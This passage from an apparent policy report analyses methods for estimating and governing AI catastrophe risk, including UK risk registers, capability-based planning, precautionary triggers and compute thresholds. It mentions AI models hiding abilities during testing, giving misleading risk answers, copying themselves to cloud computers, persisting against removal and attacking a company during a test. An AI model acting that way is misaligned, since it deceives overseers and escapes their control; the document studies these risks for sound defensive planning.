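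Many of the inputs have little support. The 60 percent failure rate for keeping an AI in a sealed environment relies partly on informal games in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. For many other barriers, the modelers acknowledge in the notes that they inferred the figure rather than taking it from a source. Some of the threat probabilities also draw on published estimates of AI catastrophe, including Carlsmith's. Those estimates already account for people's efforts to prevent a disaster, so multiplying them by the barriers' failure rates counts some of the prevention twice.

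The modelers find it reassuring that their result agrees with expert surveys, but many of the model's inputs came from expert surveys and estimates, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. A fifth of the total comes from people misusing an AI that obeys them, which is a serious danger but not a loss of human control in the usual sense.

The severity estimate contains a more basic mistake. The modelers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if humans lose control, and conclude that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. But their formula already multiplies severity by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Without that factor, the scores for the six consequences add up to about 14, which is above the scale's maximum. The calculation therefore provides no evidence that a loss of control would usually be mild.

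The bow-tie lists barriers that people can debate, and anyone can replace a number and recalculate. But as a measurement, the 12.8 percent adds little to the opinions used to calculate it.

### CARMA's adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA) claims less precision for its method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a workbook that guides assessors through an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it could plausibly be and the others stayed the same. They consider harm from dangerous things the AI does well, from its mistakes, and from combinations of the two.

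The assessors then write out the steps from the feature to the harm. For misuse, a simple version is

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

They place the outcome on a six-level scale of severity and a nine-level scale of likelihood. The likelihood levels are broad bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk rating from 0 to 9.

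Assessors estimate the probability of each step using their judgment, informed by available tests, theory and past events. Broad bands suit such evidence better than a figure like 12.8 percent, but the uncertainty still grows with each step. If three steps each have a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. The lowest band is also hard to justify for AI, because the chance of a flaw in the argument will nearly always be far greater than one in a trillion.

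When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, much as in other forms of expert elicitation. If they still disagree, the workbook uses the highest well-justified estimate, so that averaging doesn't hide a danger only one person has noticed. Larger teams will therefore tend to produce higher ratings, and two companies' results are comparable only if their teams worked in similar ways.

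The summary ratings reflect the worst single scenario, not the combined risk of all scenarios. A system with one route to disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 probability gets the same top rating as a system with 50 independent routes at that probability, although the second system's total risk is about 5 percent. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader can spot the difference.

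Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that organizations use the workbook to carry out the map and measure functions of NIST's framework. This would help with one weakness of the framework by giving an unprecedented risk a rating and a written argument when it might otherwise go unrated. The rating would still be a judgment. The workbook's main value is that assessors must record their evidence and assumptions for each scenario, so others can check them and object to a particular step.

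### Harms nobody has listed

A model can estimate the probability only of the routes to disaster that someone has put into it. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term for the routes it leaves out. If a model has three independent routes, each with a 1 percent probability, the total is about 3 percent. Adding a 5 percent probability for unknown routes raises it to 7.8 percent, and most of the estimate then comes from routes that nobody has described. SaferAI's models set this term to zero for simplicity, and Murray and colleagues do not claim to have included every route.

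Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to shrink the unknown part. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Ordinary risk analysis concentrates on the first group. They want organizations to keep writing detailed scenarios that move events from the third group into the second, then have insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each scenario.

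This approach follows an exercise under a US law on terrorism insurance, in which insurers receive a description of an invented attack and estimate their losses. One scenario specifies the time and street corner of a car bomb in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive cesium in the car and the wind direction. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area and work out what it would have to pay.

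Carpenter and colleagues want the people who invent scenarios to work independently of those who estimate how likely the scenarios are. Details make a story more convincing even though each one makes it less probable, so writers are likely to overestimate the probability of their own scenarios. Writers who also had to defend a probability might leave out the strangest ideas, which the exercise needs most. Separate estimates can also calm people when they show that a frightening scenario requires a long series of unlikely events.

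The Atlanta exercise is easier than pricing an AI catastrophe in one important way, because its instructions require insurers to estimate the losses from the attack but not its likelihood. For human extinction, the size of the loss is easier to estimate than the probability, and underwriters have no better data on the probability than anyone else. Separating the two estimates removes one source of bias but does not supply the missing evidence about probability.

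It is also hard to know when the list of scenarios is long enough. Suppose the scenarios from a team's first meeting have a combined probability of 0.4 percent a year, and later meetings add 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 percentage points. The shrinking additions suggest that the team has found most of what it can find, but a team with different blind spots might still add a great deal.

### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

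Jackson and colleagues, who include developers of SaferAI's and CARMA's methods, based their study on a workshop with 22 experts. They acknowledge that many questions remain open.

The workshop found no good way to validate the models. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to compare these models with, and their purpose is to help prevent the first one. Analysts can check how much the result changes when they adjust an input. This shows which inputs matter most, but a model whose result barely changes can still be wrong. Analysts can also check single steps, for example by comparing the model's figure for how much AI helps novice hackers with the result of a trial. For loss of control, the steps that researchers can test safely are mostly the early ones.

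The participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. More steps make it easier to see where a safeguard would help, but each step needs a number, and when data are poor the extra detail can give a false impression of accuracy. The models also tend to describe one attack against a defender who never reacts, whereas real attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within hours. Modelers could include this adaptation, but that would require even more uncertain inputs. They could instead update simple models often, but the field lacks the people and money to do so.

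Language models used as experts are cheap and don't get tired, but they may share the weaknesses of the systems whose risks they are estimating. A capable model might even have a reason to give misleading answers. If an AI hides its abilities during testing, or testers fail to bring them out, every risk model that relies on the test scores will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others once a risk model includes it.

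Many current risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because their scenarios cover only part of what could go wrong. A high lower bound can justify a safeguard, but a lower bound cannot show that a risk is below a company's tolerance, as NIST's Measure 2.6 requires. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Engineers can often derive such guarantees from a machine's design. Developers do not design an AI model's inner workings in that way, so they have little to derive a guarantee from.

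The workshop's participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models built on different assumptions. The estimated yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks might be $1 billion in one model and $50 billion in another, yet in both, better monitoring might prevent more harm than stricter filters. A company could act on that ranking without knowing which total is right. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the numbers in both models came from the same few experts.

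## How national risk assessments rate events that have never happened

Governments prepare for floods, pandemics, wars and power cuts from the same budget, so they need a way to compare these risks, including events that have never happened. The United Kingdom has published its comparison, the National Risk Register, since 2008. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), came out in July. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

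### The register's method

In the UK, each risk belongs to a government department, which writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown germ ("disease X"), half the population falls ill.

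The department then estimates the scenario's likelihood, which the UK Government's *Risk assessments* defines as the chance that it happens at least once in a set period. The period is two years for malicious acts, which can change quickly, and five years for everything else. The table converts the five-year figures into yearly ones.

| Likelihood level | Chance within five years | Equivalent chance per year |
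|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1–5.6% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% |

Impact also has five levels, from minor to catastrophic. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic losses and disruption to essential services. The most severe consequences determine the score. Officials then plot likelihood against impact on a matrix. Disease X has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, which makes it one of the most serious risks in the register.

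### Likelihood without a record

Departments use historical data and numerical models where they have them and qualitative evidence where they don't. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the results. For an event with no record, the likelihood estimate is therefore an expert judgment, with the usual weaknesses of such judgments.

The scenario is also supposed to have some basis in evidence. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) told departments to use background information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Disease X meets this standard fairly easily because pandemics have happened many times, even though the germ is unknown. The register also includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. Such a miscalculation has never led to a nuclear war, but analysts can study arsenals, false alarms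 and past crises. For an irreversible loss of control over AI, they can study only tests and much smaller incidents.

The likelihood assigned to a loss of control would depend heavily on which scenario a department chose. If it chose human extinction, it could use the 2022 tournament's median forecasts, which were 3 percent by 2100 from AI experts and 0.38 percent from superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these come to about 0.19 and 0.02 percent in any five-year period. Both fall in the matrix's lowest band, so the two groups would get the same rating even though their forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

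If the department instead chose the Delphi study's broader catastrophe, in which AI pursues its own goals, the experts' average estimate of about 17 percent would fall in the second-highest band. The incident record can't be used to determine which band is right for an irreversible loss of control, because three years without one are compatible with all five bands.

The method also has a circular step. A department must leave out highly unlikely extremes before it rates the scenario, but to do that it must already have some idea of how likely they are. If officials assume that extinction is too far-fetched to be a reasonable worst case, nobody will estimate its likelihood.

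### AI as a chronic risk

The 2026 guide classifies AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that wears down the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are also chronic risks. Acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (UK Government, 2025) covers 26 of them.

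Departments must also show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. The guide's example is that AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and easier to launch. This captures how AI affects dangers already listed in the assessment, much as SaferAI's models do. But the assessment may have no entry for a harm that begins with an AI system acting outside human control.

The chronic label suits a loss of control too gradual to date, but an escape that unfolds over a weekend would be a sudden event by the guide's definition. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guide published in July kept that classification.

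### The House of Lords report

A committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, examined the whole system during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords, 2021), found that the government's method was biased against unlikely, high-impact events.

At the time, officials assessed every risk over two years. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat, defended the short period, arguing that uncertainty grows with time. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". A disaster with a 1 percent chance each year has a 2 percent chance of happening within two years and a 14 percent chance within 15. The annual risk is the same in both cases, but the two-year figure makes it much easier to put off an expensive precaution.

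A short period can also miss a risk that is growing quickly. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British center for data science and AI, wanted officials to record how fast each risk could move from unlikely to likely. This matters for AI because METR expected robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The committee also doubted the likelihood scores. It found that the uncertainty for some risks spans at least a factor of ten. Each of the middle bands in the current register spans a factor of five, so an estimate that uncertain can cover two or three of them. Showing the estimate as a dot on the matrix makes it look much more precise. The committee concluded that the matrix could mislead officials and give them false confidence.

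### What went wrong with Covid-19

The 2017 register had two entries for new epidemics, both with a likelihood of 4 out of 5. In the influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. In the scenario for other emerging diseases, which included new coronaviruses, several thousand people fell ill and up to 100 died. Covid-19, caused by a new coronavirus, later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

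Officials had therefore foreseen a disaster of about the right size but expected the wrong disease. Hargreaves told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be influenza. The plans that followed did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

Better scores alone would not have prepared the country for a pandemic. In 2016 the government ran one exercise on pandemic influenza and another on a coronavirus. The influenza exercise showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, and the coronavirus exercise exposed problems with quarantine and protective equipment that came up again in 2020. The committee found that the government had not acted on central lessons of the influenza exercise.

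Officials can also overlook events that have happened before. Volcanoes erupt often in Iceland, but neither the 2008 nor the 2010 register mentioned them. In April 2010, ash from the Eyjafjallajökull volcano closed 300 airports in 12 countries and cost airlines $1.7 billion.

### What the government changed

The committee wanted a five-year period for all risks, with an extra 15-year assessment for chronic, low-likelihood and especially serious ones. It asked for several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and for a second matrix that plots impact against the country's vulnerability. It also recommended grouping risks by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn's system. One of his groups, "Pandora's box", is for risks whose likelihood and impact are uncertain and whose damage would be widespread and irreversible. An irreversible loss of control over AI would fit there without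 anyone having to choose a likelihood band.

The government agreed in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Government, 2022) to assess risks over periods of up to five years where appropriate, allow multiple scenarios, update risks continuously and assess chronic risks separately. It kept the two-year period for malicious risks because it considered longer estimates too uncertain. It promised only to consider Renn's groups and a greater focus on vulnerability, and it did not commit to the 15-year assessments. A minister later told the Lords that the government had accepted nearly all the recommendations "in whole or in part" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

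The way officials score impact also appears to have changed. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that officials averaged the scores for different kinds of harm, which he thought meaningless. If a disaster scores 5 for loss of life and 1 for each of the other six kinds of harm, the average is only 1.6. Under the current rule, the score depends mainly on the most severe consequences.

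The five-year period helps with rare natural disasters but suits AI less well. An AI agent that escapes on its own is not obviously a malicious threat, so officials would presumably assess it over five years. But they assess malicious threats over only two years because those threats change quickly, and AI models change at least as quickly.

In November 2026, a second Lords committee reported that most resilience plans were out of date because they dealt with one emergency at a time, whereas several could happen together or trigger each other (*Are we ready?*, House of Lords, 2026). The committee called for a single national strategy with regular tests (*Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, UK Parliament, 2026).

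### The American assessment

The United States has attempted a comparison of only the worst events. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilization or cause extinction within 30 years. The research organization RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

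Scientists can estimate how often large asteroid impacts and eruptions occur from craters and ash deposits, and they can study past pandemics. RAND had no comparable frequency for AI. It mainly described how AI could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by making nuclear war or a pandemic more likely or by reducing people's power over their own institutions, and it stressed that these paths were very uncertain. Assessing AI alongside asteroids helped establish that governments should plan for both, but without a frequency for AI, RAND couldn't determine which risk was larger.

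In October 2025, RAND researchers published an outline of how governments could plan their response to a loss of control. Governments can make such plans without first agreeing on how likely a loss of control is.

### Capability-based planning

Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do in an emergency. Planners write a varied set of scenarios, list the responses each one would require and look for responses that would help in many of them, such as supplying backup generators, which are useful whether a storm, a cyberattack or an AI agent has cut off the electricity. Defense planners have used the approach since the early 2000s. The UK similarly combines the common consequences of the risks in its classified assessment, such as power cuts and mass illness, into a set of planning assumptions.

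In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI. They object that Britain's classified assessment requires a likelihood for every risk and leaves out those below one in 100,000 a year. The tournament's superforecasters estimated a risk of extinction from AI that is above this threshold, at about one in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over time. But an official who trusted an estimate below the threshold could leave the risk out.

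The team chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological harm and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, they picked three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had repeatedly improved itself. This method selects scenarios for variety rather than probability. It also guards against a problem with an earlier American list, in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism and the resulting preparations were skewed towards terrorism too.

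A capability in this scheme is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off computing power. Raters judge whether each scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

### A worked example

One of the paper's examples is an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Suppose a government has the power to shut such computers down. Raters look for the earliest moment when the power is needed, the government would know about the problem and agree to act, and the shutdown could reach the right machines. The timeline in this example is invented.

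| Moment | Needed? | Would the government know and agree? | Can it reach the machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copies itself and nobody notices | Yes | No | No |
| Six hours later, the developer finds out but can't locate the copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| A day later, a cloud company identifies the machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The raters judge the shutdown at the third moment. They might give it 2 for effectiveness, because the model may have made other copies by then, and 2 for side effects, because other customers would lose service. They might also find that the response would fail without the shutdown, because only a government could compel an unwilling cloud company. And they might find that a government could not improvise the legal powers and contacts before the model spread further.

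Different governments can apply different rules to the same ratings without estimating the probability that a model will escape. The shutdown passes a "no-regret" rule, which requires at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. It also passes a rule that selects effective measures with no substitute. It fails a rule that accepts only decisive measures, those rated 3 for effectiveness.

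The example also shows a gap that a likelihood score would not. A day passed before anyone could use the shutdown power, so the government would gain more from finding the copy sooner than from strengthening that power.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They present the results as an illustration.

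Bringing government institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule that accepts only decisive measures. Bringing institutions together helped in most scenarios but was decisive in just 4 percent, while containing an AI system already in use was decisive in 32 percent.

Loss-of-control scenarios were the hardest to improvise for. In 62 percent of the pairings of a capability with one of these scenarios, the government would need the capability but could not produce it in time without preparation, compared with 36 percent for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is correct, a government that builds half of the capabilities might get much less than half the protection.

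The researchers also compared their scenarios with five that the UK government published for AI in 2030. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes these as running from "slow burn" to "take-off". Every crisis fitted at least two of the government's scenarios, although the set as a whole suited take-off better. This makes it harder for officials to dismiss a crisis as outside their own planning, though it does not make the crisis likely.

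The method leaves out probabilities, but the choice of scenarios can still bias its results. If every scenario counts equally, adding five more about cyberattacks makes defenses against them look more valuable. The team acknowledges this and publishes its selection rules so that others can object to them. Its ratings of responses that no government has tried are informed guesses.

### Decisions that still need a probability

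Capability-based planning works best for cheap preparations. A government can decide which agency would lead the response to an escaped model, and exchange phone numbers with the main cloud companies, without knowing whether the chance of an escape is 10 percent or 0.01 percent. The probability matters when a measure has serious side effects or costs billions that could go to hospitals or flood defenses instead. The ratings put capabilities in a rough order but do not determine how much to spend on them.

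They also can't determine whether a company should release a model. Suppose the invoice company has arranged for its bank to freeze its accounts within minutes if an agent starts sending money to strangers. That precaution makes sense for any agent, but the managers still don't know whether to give this one access to the accounts. To decide, they need a rough idea of what they would gain from the access and how much it would raise the chance of a loss. A government deciding about a new AI model is in the same position, and its power to shut the model down may not work every time.

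Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers, so their method identifies which capabilities a government should have but not when it should start funding them. Timing is critical for an irreversible loss of control, because every capability on the list has to work while people can still regain control, and a government that starts preparing when the crisis begins may have only hours.

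## Rules that require precautions before harm is observed

Governments and companies can set precautionary triggers in advance, which are conditions that require protective action before harm happens. A trigger does not require a past incident, so it can work for unprecedented risks as long as someone can observe the condition.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose the invoice company fears that its agent will learn to send payments without a clerk's approval. Once a month, an auditor gives the agent 100 practice payments on a copy of the company's system and counts how often it gets past the approval step. The company's trigger has five parts.

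| Part | The company's rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of practice payments in which the agent gets past approval |
| Threshold | 30 percent, the level at which the managers expect serious losses |
| Safety margin | 20 points, so the company acts at 10 percent |
| Required action | Cut off the agent's access to the bank accounts |
| Decision-maker | The auditor, who did not choose the agent |

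If the rule named no action, the company would start arguing about what to do only after it found out that its agent was dangerous. The manager who bought the agent could find a reason to discount every bad result if the decision were his.

The margin has to cover the agent's progress while the company prepares, plus any error in the test. If the score rises by g points a month, preparation takes t months and the test can understate the agent's ability by e points, the margin should be at least

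g × t + e

If the score rises by 3 points a month, clerks need four months of training to take over, and the test result can be 8 points too low, the company needs a margin of 3 × 4 + 8 = 20 points.

The formula assumes steady progress. If the company switches to a new agent that gets past approval 45 percent of the time, the score can jump from 5 percent to far above the threshold between two tests. No margin would give warning of that jump, and the company could act in time only if it had already trained the clerks.

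### Capability, estimated risk and computing power

The invoice company's trigger is based on capability, which testers can check before anyone uses the system and without knowing how likely harm is. But a capability can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. Touzet and colleagues point out that capability scores leave out how attackers behave and which targets they choose.

A trigger can also use estimated risk, for example by forbidding a release if the chance of a catastrophe exceeds one in a million per year. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and a regulator compares the result with a limit chosen beforehand. This is the most direct trigger because it uses the quantity people care about. But credible estimates of the risk of an irreversible loss of control differ so widely that the choice of estimator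 would largely decide the outcome.

Of the three indicators, the number of computing operations used to train a model is the simplest and the easiest to check, but it is the least closely connected to harm. A developer can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended its use on the grounds that ever larger training runs had been producing more capable models, which could do more harm. The paper also recommended that regulators update compute thresholds and combine them with other measures.

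### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

Anthropic used a capability trigger in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy pairs dangerous capabilities with sets of protections called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. A model crosses the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

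The policy requires the stronger ASL-3 protections for any model that reaches the threshold or that Anthropic has not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. An unclear test result therefore leads to more protection.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold but had improved on tasks related to making biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare stronger protections for its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need them. In the formula above, this reduces the preparation time t almost to zero.

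Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so it turned them on and kept testing. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved too little to come near the threshold.

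The main new protection was a set of classifiers, language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past all of a model's safeguards. Its experts thought attackers would need help over a long period, so a trick that works once would be of little use to them. The company also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the very large weights and would be easier to catch.

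These protections blocked some legitimate questions and used extra computing power. Vetted organizations could apply for exemptions, and Anthropic could remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Acting on uncertain evidence was easier because the drawbacks were fairly small, the decision was reversible, and Anthropic could still release the model.

### OpenAI's similar decisions

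OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High capability threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, each might add a little help without crossing the threshold, even if the total became large.

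OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached High capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It gave the same reason in February 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High capability in cybersecurity.

The best available check on the two biological decisions is Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Its null result makes a false alarm more plausible but is too imprecise to settle whether either company was right. The trial came out nine months after the release of Opus 4, so a company that had waited for it would have gone without the protections for those months and still not had a clear answer.

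### Later thresholds and sudden jumps

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a step change in advance.

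A safety margin fails when a model's capabilities jump suddenly. A company that tests a finished model before release can still keep a dangerous one from the public, but its own staff may already be using it. That internal use is one of the main dangers for loss of control.

Indicators of AI's role in research can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. A company that set a limit of 25 percent and checked it twice a year could have been far below the limit at one check and above it at the next.

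One possible answer is to measure something that changes more predictably. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic and agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

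Kaplan also gave reasons not to rely on loss alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A company that reached a limit on loss could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might create safety problems of its own. He preferred to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can escape monitoring and how much of AI development they carry out.

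### The European code of practice

Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Stix and colleagues note that the code lists loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories must assess and reduce. Signatories therefore can't omit it for lack of incidents, which is why NIST omitted it from its generative AI profile.

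A signatory first identifies how its model might contribute to a loss of control, for example by deceiving people, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals. The signatory then models the steps from that behavior to harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The company also has to write criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers of risk that include at least one the model has not yet reached. The tiers have to refer to capabilities and may also use a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. A safety margin must allow for tests that understate the model's ability, improvements after testing and safeguards that fail. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to take further measures, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

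These requirements cover all five parts of a trigger. The tiers must be measurable, but the code lets companies use qualitative judgment for the hardest step, linking a tier to actual harm. An estimate of risk can be a number, a word such as "moderate", or a position in a table, such as "unlikely" combined with "high impact". This lets companies assess loss of control without an incident history, but it also lets them comply with a judgment that outsiders can't check, much like Anthropic's "very low".

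The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Fines for violations can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has had the power to impose them only since August 2, 2026, so any enforcement record is at most four months long. It's too early to tell whether the Commission would reject a company's acceptance criteria for being too lax.

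### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 defines frontier models by computing power, as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

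A company that crosses the threshold mainly has to disclose information and does not have to add a safeguard. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks.

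In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the company's count includes reinforcement learning, so it appears to measure the same thing as the law.

The law still applies to Anthropic, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models were above the threshold and that several versions of Claude Opus, probably including 4.7, were below it. If he is right, California's reporting rules would not have covered Opus 4.7 when it attacked a real company during a test, however much harm it had done. Anthropic publishes assessments of many of its models anyway, but a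 less careful company might not.

More efficient training widens the gap. Nesov considered a case in which training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods could train an equally capable model with a third as many. That model would take 10²⁶ operations, which does not exceed the threshold. After another threefold improvement, it would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵.

Developers are building larger models, so more of them exceed any fixed compute threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

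Raising California's computing threshold would exempt many ordinary models but miss more of the efficient, capable ones. Lowering it would do the opposite, so changing the number cannot correct both errors. The state's technology department reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes. A low computing threshold could still be useful for deciding which models to test, if the test results determined which safeguards each model needed.

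### NIST's instruction to stop

NIST's framework has no computing threshold, but NIST says an organization should safely stop developing and using an AI system that presents an unacceptable level of risk until the risks are under control. It gives three examples of such situations: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

People can often recognize severe harm when it occurs, but a catastrophic risk is only a possibility, so deciding whether one is present depends on what evidence someone accepts. NIST names no test result, probability or warning sign that would settle that question, and it leaves the decision to the organization that would have to stop. The instruction therefore includes an action and a condition for restarting, but no indicator, threshold or margin.

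The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much this leaves to a company's judgment. A company that agreed with Cotra that the incident was a long step towards an AI takeover might conclude that a catastrophic risk was present and stop. One that agreed with Woodward that it was simple cheating could carry on, and both could say they had followed NIST's framework.

Organizations can define for themselves when a catastrophic risk is present. For example, a company could decide to treat one as present if agents keep an unauthorized copy of themselves running for 24 hours while a security team tries to remove it. People could disagree with that definition but still check whether the company followed it. NIST could ask for such a definition in the revised framework it is preparing.

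### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could force a leading model off the market without first publishing a threshold. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that on June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. It took both offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

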